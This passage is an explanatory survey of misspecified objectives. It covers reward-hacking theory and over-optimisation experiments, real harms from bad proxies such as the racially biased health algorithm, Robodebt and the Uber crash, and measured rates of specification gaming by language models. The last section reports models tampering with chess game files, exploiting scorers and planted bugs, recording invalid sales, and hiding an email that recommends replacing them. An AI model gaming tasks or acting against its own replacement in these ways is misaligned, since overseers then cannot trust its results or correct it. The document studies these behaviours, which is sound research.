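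Objectives can also fail by rewarding a means as though it were an end, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for the means can cause this failure. In its example, an agent can pass through an intermediate state on the way to a valuable final goal. The proxy is correct except that it pays one twentieth of the final reward for each step spent in the intermediate state. Suppose the final goal pays 1,000 points, but the agent then needs 100 steps before it can collect them again. Pursuing the goal earns about 10 points a step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 50, so the agent never goes on to the goal. OpenAI's circling boat had a similar incentive.

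Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could keep every unmentioned attribute as it is, which would make gains on the proxy real gains, but nobody knows how to enforce that for a long, unwritten list of attributes. Or people could revise the proxy as conditions change. In the hospital, they would switch the target to cleaning once cleaning became more urgent. Revision is mathematically guaranteed to improve outcomes only if the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly for people to respond. Wiener had reached a similar condition about fast machines sixty years earlier, by a different route.

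### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but can be optimised without making the true outcome worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this property formally. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the expected proxy reward can never reduce the expected true reward.

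They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two clean. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. Among the eight combinations of rooms the robot could clean, none scores higher on this proxy than a combination the owner prefers.

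The harmless simplification becomes hackable if the robot can choose its actions at random, even though the rewards and the house stay the same. One policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, which earns an expected half point on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen, which earns nothing on the proxy and a full point on the true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner prefers the second.

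Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so a reward function rises steadily in one direction across the space of these frequencies. Unless the proxy and the true reward rise in the same direction, there is some direction in which one goes up and the other goes down. If policies in the set can be varied slightly in every direction, some change of policy will therefore raise one reward and lower the other. This is still possible among policies that score well on the proxy and among nearly deterministic ones, so neither restriction makes the proxy unhackable.

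A finite list of policies has gaps between its members, which is why the robot with eight choices could have a useful proxy. Skalse and colleagues stated that any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one straight line. The condition is needed because, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks A above B, a proxy that distinguishes them must either agree completely or reverse the order. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that exploit errors in a learned model of their environment, where it finds no counterpart to the guarantee for finite lists.

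Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even when the only conflict involves a policy that no training run would ever find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes might solve climate change. That policy would have a high true reward and a low proxy reward, but its existence is no reason to worry about the dishwashing score. If a proxy is hackable, harm is possible in principle, but we can't infer how likely it is.

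*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what engineers need. It starts with an existing policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the existing one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition would allow a proxy that sometimes misleads, as long as optimising it still leaves people better off than they were.

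### Experiments with stronger optimisation

Experiments can show how often the harm occurs. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and recorded the true reward as well. The largest agents' neural networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending on the task.

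In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, cars joined a busy highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge their car while slowing the others only slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway never had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress.

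Pan and colleagues called these shifts phase transitions and warned that developers cannot detect them by extrapolating trends from smaller models. However, four of the proxies they tested caused no fall in the true reward. In Riverraid, larger agents rewarded for surviving while shooting little also scored more points, because they passed more checkpoints. In these simulations, a faulty proxy caused harm only when it had a gap that a more capable agent could exploit, as Krakovna and colleagues had argued.

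Gao and colleagues measured the effect for language models in the same year. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

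They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the language model itself. The gold score first rose and then fell with both methods, following two different formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, measures how far optimisation has gone. The number α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the reward model, and for best-of-n the peak is at d = α/(2β).

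Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls to about 0.66 with 60,000 answers, and the whole gain is gone with about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers and then tested it at up to 60,000, so its fit at the higher numbers was a real prediction.

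They explain the two parts of the curve with the variants described above. Regressional error lowers the initial slope but cannot make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the language model produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and the reward model may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps.

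Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not give a better gold score at the same distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same distance, so the larger model did not over-optimise more. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' findings, but the two models differ only fivefold in size, much less than theirs, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

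Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for it, a practical gap because developers have to decide how much data to buy.

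Developers can also collect new judgements and retrain the reward model as they go. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

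*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with legal reasoning models, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The proxy rewarded surface features of the answers, and training increased those features as far as the maximum answer length allowed. Training would have looked successful to anyone who plotted only the proxy. The result looks like the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation is useless but not harmful.

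### When a proxy is safe enough

The strongest protection is a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. If the hiring test is never wrong by more than half a point for anyone, the person hired can be at most one point less able than the best applicant, whether ten people apply or ten million. In the worst case, the winner's score is half a point too high and the best applicant's is half a point too low. But the limit has to hold for every option the search can reach, including strange ones, and a low average error on ordinary cases does not establish that.

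Leaving something essential out of a target creates an unbounded error. The hospital's managers would make the same choices if their target were ln a instead of a. True utility is ln a + ln b, so that target is off by ln b, which falls without limit as cleaning (b) approaches zero. Designers can remove the error by adding cleaning to the target, or limit it by setting a minimum cleaning budget. They don't have to list everything people value, only the things the system could reduce far enough to matter.

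When designers can't guarantee either condition, they can still optimise weakly, by choosing among fewer options, training for less time or keeping the system close to behaviour that people have already checked. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies or the optimisation for this reason, and testing a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it. The point at which further optimisation does harm differs between proxies, and designers can't find it from the proxy's score, which usually keeps rising after the true value has peaked. They have to measure the intended outcome separately. This is expensive, which is usually why people chose a proxy, but measuring a sample of cases may be enough to show when to stop.

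## How have badly chosen objectives harmed people in deployed decision systems?

Most systems that have hurt people through a bad objective calculated what they were built to calculate, rather than exploiting a loophole, and an organisation acted on the result. Such faults can go unnoticed for years because they are harder to see than OpenAI's boat going round in circles. A patient whom a hospital never calls, for example, does not know that the hospital had a list of patients to call. In the cases below, the designers chose a bad proxy, wrote a bad rule or left out a situation that was bound to occur. The human checks that should have caught the error were usually weak, missing or ignored.

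### Medical spending as a stand-in for medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to decide who would benefit most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

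The software uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of predicted cost. It referred others above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The objective was to forecast spending accurately, but the stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs.

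The forecasts were accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that discrimination and mistrust also reduce the care Black patients receive. Because less was spent on their care, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, and White patients had 3.8. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure.

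This proxy is worse than the unreliable hiring test described earlier. That test's errors fell on applicants at random, so the company could expect less of whoever scored highest. Here the error depends on race, and discounting every score equally would not change the ranking. A better forecast of spending wouldn't help either, because the spending itself is unequal.

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues found that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, which is the study's best-known figure. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No predictor they built achieved this. They trained three new predictors that differed only in their target, using the hospital's data. The table shows whom each one placed in the top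 3 per cent.

| Target of the prediction | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, but that group then accounted for less of the hospital's spending. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was one aim of the programme and that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. The ten most widely used products were all judged on how well they predicted cost, so the proxy looked fine by the industry's usual test.

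*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covers one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. The exact percentages may well differ, but the manufacturer found the same pattern when it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

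They planned to put an improved target into a later version of the product, but it is unclear whether that version reached hospitals. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment, and the published study did not name the product or its developer. Patients therefore could not learn from the study whether this software had scored them.

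### Engagement as a stand-in for what people value

Social media companies also rank people's options by a prediction. They train models to predict whether a user will like, share or comment on each post, then add up the predictions, weighted by type of response, and show the posts with the highest totals first. Engagement is the proxy for the intended outcome, which is harder to define than in a hospital because the company wants revenue and users want posts they will be glad to have seen.

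Facebook's January 2018 change to its news feed is the best-documented case. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" among friends and family over passive reading and watching. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published details from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One version of the formula for ranking posts gave one point for a like, five for a simple reshare or an emoji reaction, and 30 for a substantial comment.

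These weights, 1 for a like and 30 for a substantial comment, can rank a furious political post above a friend's holiday photo. Suppose a user has a 30 per cent chance of liking the photo and a 1 per cent chance of writing a substantial comment on it. The photo scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the user has a 5 per cent chance of liking the political post and a 5 per cent chance of writing a substantial comment on it, the post scores 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55 and appears first. The formula counts such a comment as a meaningful interaction even when it is part of an argument with a stranger.

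Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had moved towards more negative posts because of the new ranking. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, in which the parties looked for a weakness in the formula and adapted to it while the software went on applying it. Facebook denied to the Journal that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. It had reduced the weight on predicted reshares for political and health posts, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend that reduction if it would noticeably lower the company's metric for "meaningful social interactions".

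The documents are good evidence of what employees believed, but experiments are better evidence of the effect on users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for people with the tweets they would have seen in reverse chronological order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24 standard deviations). Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them (by 0.17 standard deviations).

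When asked which tweets they valued, people in the same experiment rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political choices lower, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what people valued in tweets generally, but a bad one for political tweets. An average over all tweets would not have shown this difference, much as average accuracy on cost did not show the gap in illness.

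*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) used experiments and a simulation to examine how this amplification happens. People with extreme views engage more actively, so a ranking that rewards engagement moves the posts they like up the list, where more moderate users see them and start clicking on them too. Rewarding engagement made extreme content more visible, while personalisation had the stronger effect on polarisation. The simulation matched the experiments closely, with a correlation of 0.97. However, the experiments used hard news, which is already controversial, and measured clicks rather than changes in belief.

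Whether feeds change beliefs is much less certain. In an experiment with more than 20,000 Facebook users, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for about three months around the 2020 US election, while a control group kept the usual engagement-ranked feed. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platform, but their polarisation did not change significantly, and they saw more content from untrustworthy sources than the control group did. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, for ten days before the 2024 election. Moving hostile partisan posts down improved people's feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

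A 2026 *Nature* study by Gauthier and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. For seven weeks in 2023, the researchers randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on made people's views on some political issues more conservative, but switching it off did not make them less so. One reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as the Facebook one did, could miss such an effect. Still, neither switch had a significant effect on hostility between the parties.

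There is fairly strong evidence that engagement ranking shows people angrier political material than they would choose for themselves, but only weak evidence that it has divided whole societies. Large platforms still rank mainly by predicted behaviour, although since 2023 European Union law has required them to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

### A welfare rule that assumed steady wages

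The central step in Australia's Robodebt scheme was dividing one number by another. The scheme had no model, no training data and nothing that searched for a high score, and some people would not call it AI.

The Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they reported. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, describes how the scheme spread a person's income evenly over the longer period and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with the person's own reports. If the two differed, the person had to explain the discrepancy, and anyone who failed to do so owed a debt.

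Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing, and receives A$500 a fortnight. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 should receive only A$50. The calculation therefore finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. She owes nothing. (These figures are invented and the benefit rule is simplified.)

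Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly vary, and many people claim benefits because their earnings have changed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He had warned about the method in 2017, when he thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

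The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts. (TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* gives A$1.76 billion as the sum recovered, but the judgment gives it as the amount claimed.) Some people fell into severe debt or went without food, and the inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

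The government set up that inquiry, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, in August 2022, and it reported in July 2023. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes wrote in her preface, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable" method became government policy, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

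The designers of most laboratory cases changed their objective when the results showed it was wrong. The Australian government kept its rule long after problems appeared. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, and the government had legal advice that the practice was unlawful. Beach found that the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, more than two years before the scheme ended. The bad rule accounts for the first wrong debts, but explaining the later ones also requires knowing why officials and ministers kept it.

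The parties settled the first class action in 2020, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. The government agreed to refund more than A$720 million, drop about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. After evidence from the Royal Commission reopened the case, lawyers added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to it. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) counts about 125,000 registered claimants and puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

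That works out at an average of at most about A$3,500 per claimant, after A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation. In August, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the funder had since gone to the appeals court over its share. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that claimants who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who ask for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

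Public bodies elsewhere have made similar mistakes. MiDAS, a system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud, shared some of Robodebt's arithmetic, because it could spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks. In England, the exam regulator Ofqual needed a way to award grades after the government cancelled the 2020 exams.

| | MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | A-level grades, England, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
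| Intended outcome | Catch people who claimed benefits dishonestly | Give each pupil a fair grade without inflating grades nationally |
| Rule | Treat mismatched records or an unanswered questionnaire as fraud | Fit each school's pupils, in their teachers' rank order, to grades based largely on the school's past results |
| Step to the harm | The system issued fraud findings by itself, with penalties of up to four times the benefit | A very able pupil at a school with weak past results could miss a grade they would have earned |
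| Scale | The state reviewed about 22,000 automatic findings and found no fraud in 93 per cent | About 39 per cent of grades were lower than teachers had estimated |
| What followed | Michigan ended the automatic findings in 2015 and agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022 | The government withdrew the calculated grades after four days and let teachers' estimates stand where they were higher |
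| Main fault | Bad rule and missing human review | Bad proxy, since a school's history says little about one pupil |

Ofqual's model did much of what its designers asked by keeping the national distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, but it failed on the part of the intended outcome that mattered most to each pupil. Its failure also came to light fastest, because every pupil received a grade on the same morning and could compare it with their teachers' expectations. Robodebt's letters, by contrast, reached people one at a time.

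### A pedestrian where the software expected none

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed what the software did second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

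The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software used an object's class and past positions to predict where it would go. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. It changed Herzberg's classification many times and never classified her as a pedestrian.

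| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
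| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software had a series of positions that would have shown somebody walking steadily across the road, but it discarded all of them.

The software's first failures were misclassifying Herzberg and losing her past positions. Accounts of the crash often blame a failure to allow for jaywalkers, and the software did have that gap, since it assigned no goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict such a path from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

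When the software finally predicted a collision, it held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over, but the software didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun. Afterwards it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The designers had not accounted for the benefit of hitting somebody at a lower speed. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit Herzberg.

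The time lost before the one-second delay mattered more than the delay itself. At about 44 mph, a car that brakes within the software's limits on force and suddenness needs roughly 40 metres to stop. Herzberg was about 107 metres away when the radar first detected her and about 22 metres away when the delay began. Braking at that point could not have prevented the collision. By a rough calculation, it would have reduced the impact speed to 30 to 35 mph, which might have improved her chances of surviving.

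Uber later changed all three parts of the design. The software kept an object's past positions when its class changed, treated crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian, and braked without the delay, even if only to soften a crash. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. Uber ran the test itself on a case it already knew, so the result shows that the fault could be corrected but is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

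This was a design omission, and nothing in it resembles gaming. The software did not gain anything by misclassifying Herzberg or by waiting.

### The people who were supposed to catch the errors

The evidence shows that human safeguards did little, although the designers of most of these systems could say that the software never had the final word. Doctors decided who joined the care programme, welfare recipients could correct the record, and a trained operator sat behind the wheel of the Uber car.

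Obermeyer and colleagues measured how much doctors' decisions corrected the score's bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band. Doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the bias, even though they knew their patients and could see more than the score. One likely reason is that a doctor looks at one patient at a time, and the bias is visible only when thousands are compared.

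Under Robodebt, the government no longer had to establish what somebody had earned in a given fortnight. Instead, recipients had to show that the average was wrong, sometimes for work done years earlier, since the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11. Michigan's questionnaires had a similar effect. Treating a lack of response as proof means that people who have moved house, lost their payslips or never opened the letter are counted as guilty.

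Uber relied on its human check more than any of the others did, because the operator was its main protection in an emergency. The NTSB found that the operator had a clear view of Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

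Uber had made that lapse more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Managers checked the videos of operators only occasionally, but still caught 18 people breaking the phone rule in less than a year. They should have concluded that a single operator was not a reliable safeguard. Uber also used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect jaywalkers, but had not designed its software to account for them.

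The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs. Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with two people in each car, a top speed of 25 mph and the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. Two years later, it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

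## How often do current AI models game their tasks, and do they know it?

Published rates of specification gaming by language models range from under 1 per cent of attempts to nearly 80 per cent. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, and much of it comes from the tests. Researchers give the models different opportunities to game the task, word the instructions differently and disagree about which actions count as gaming, so a rate means little without a description of how it was measured.

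### Two early counts

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported how often models gamed its tasks. OpenAI's o3 was then among the strongest reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer or act. It gamed 0.7 per cent of its runs on METR's general software tasks and over 30 per cent on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. In most RE-Bench tasks, the agent has to get the highest score it can and is allowed to run the scorer as it works, which gives it many chances to come across a flaw.

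Earlier that year, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, another non-profit, told agents to win at chess against Stockfish, a program that no language model can beat by fair play. The agents had access to the files that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 per cent of its attempts and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent. Older models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o, generally tried only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would fail. All these models are now obsolete, and the figures come from a task that they could not complete honestly.

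### Eight settings and the effect of training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a broader test. Besides the data-entry and customer service tasks described earlier, it includes a sales job. The model is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In another setting, the model sorts a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore, and one message recommends a better email assistant. Two coding settings, one easy and one hard, contain a test that only a wrong answer can pass. The last two settings are multiple-choice questions in which an incorrect or harmful choice earns high marks.

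Some of these actions could have an innocent explanation. For example, a model might tell the user to ignore the email because it looks like advertising. The researchers therefore ran a second version, in which the colleague recommends replacing the assistant in Slack, a workplace chat program. They counted only the difference between the two rates. If a model hid the first message in 20 per cent of runs and the second in 5 per cent, its gaming rate would be 15 per cent.

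Every leading model in the study gamed its tasks at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date.

Their experiment on training will probably stay relevant longer. It compared four pairs of open models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, including maths and code that a program can check. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent, so a model that had gamed 10 per cent of the time would end up between 13 and 27 per cent. Averaged over the models, the rate rose fourfold in the coding settings and by 43 per cent in the others. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already been trained on other reasoning models'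 written working. Without that pair, the smallest increase is 56 per cent.

The models gamed more partly because they became more capable. Before the extra training, some could not get far enough in the data-entry task to game it, much as a weaker search would miss a loophole in the older experiments. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether training had rewarded gaming directly or had taught a style of reasoning that leads to it, because they had no access to the leading models' training runs. Letting an already trained model reason more had a weaker effect. All six models they compared gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and the two Claude models gamed as much or more with reasoning switched off.

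They tried two remedies. The first was to tell the model to skip a task it could not do or to end the attempt. In the data-entry setting, this cut the gaming rate to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 per cent. It worked less well for code, and across the settings with impossible tasks it helped OpenAI's and xAI's models much more than the rest. The second remedy was to forbid the specific exploit. This lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low, and nearly eliminated gaming in the sales job, but it had little effect on code. Developers can seldom use the second remedy so precisely, because if they know the exploit in advance, they can usually close it.

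### Planted opportunities

In many studies, people or other AI models decide what counts as gaming, and both make mistakes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used a simple program instead. They placed a simulated file system beside each of 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship, and planted up to two kinds of ways to cheat in each. In single-player games, these were the hidden solution and a bug in the rules. In two-player games, they were the opponent's private instructions and a file that feeds text to the opponent. The program records a hack whenever an agent uses one of them.

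Twelve models played each game in five sequences of three rounds. The share of sequences with a hack, averaged over the four kinds of opportunity, ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A single model's rate could also differ widely between kinds of opportunity. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28 per cent of sequences. GLM-5.1 opened solutions in 10 per cent and read the opponent's instructions in 60 per cent. The prompts told the agents to follow the rules of the game and did not mention the other files. Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

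In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) set out to measure power-seeking, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting shutdown beyond what a task needs. They found little of it, but they also found specification gaming. Seven models worked as administrators of a Linux computer, on 2,800 tasks in all, and one of the seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged all the logs, including its own. Its average scores for specification gaming ranged from 0.005 for Grok 4 Fast to 0.084 for GPT-5.2 and 0.089 for GPT-5 mini. Azarm and colleagues corrected the power-seeking results against human judgements, but not the gaming scores.

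Grok 4 Fast gamed its tasks least often, partly because it gave up. It tried a hard task for four or five turns before moving on, and it never opened the files that contained the tests. It completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks in any condition, while GPT-5.2 reached 75 per cent. Azarm and colleagues concluded that gaming requires the ability to work out how a test operates, pressure to succeed and an unwillingness to accept failure. A low rate of gaming can therefore mean either that a model is honest or that it stops early.

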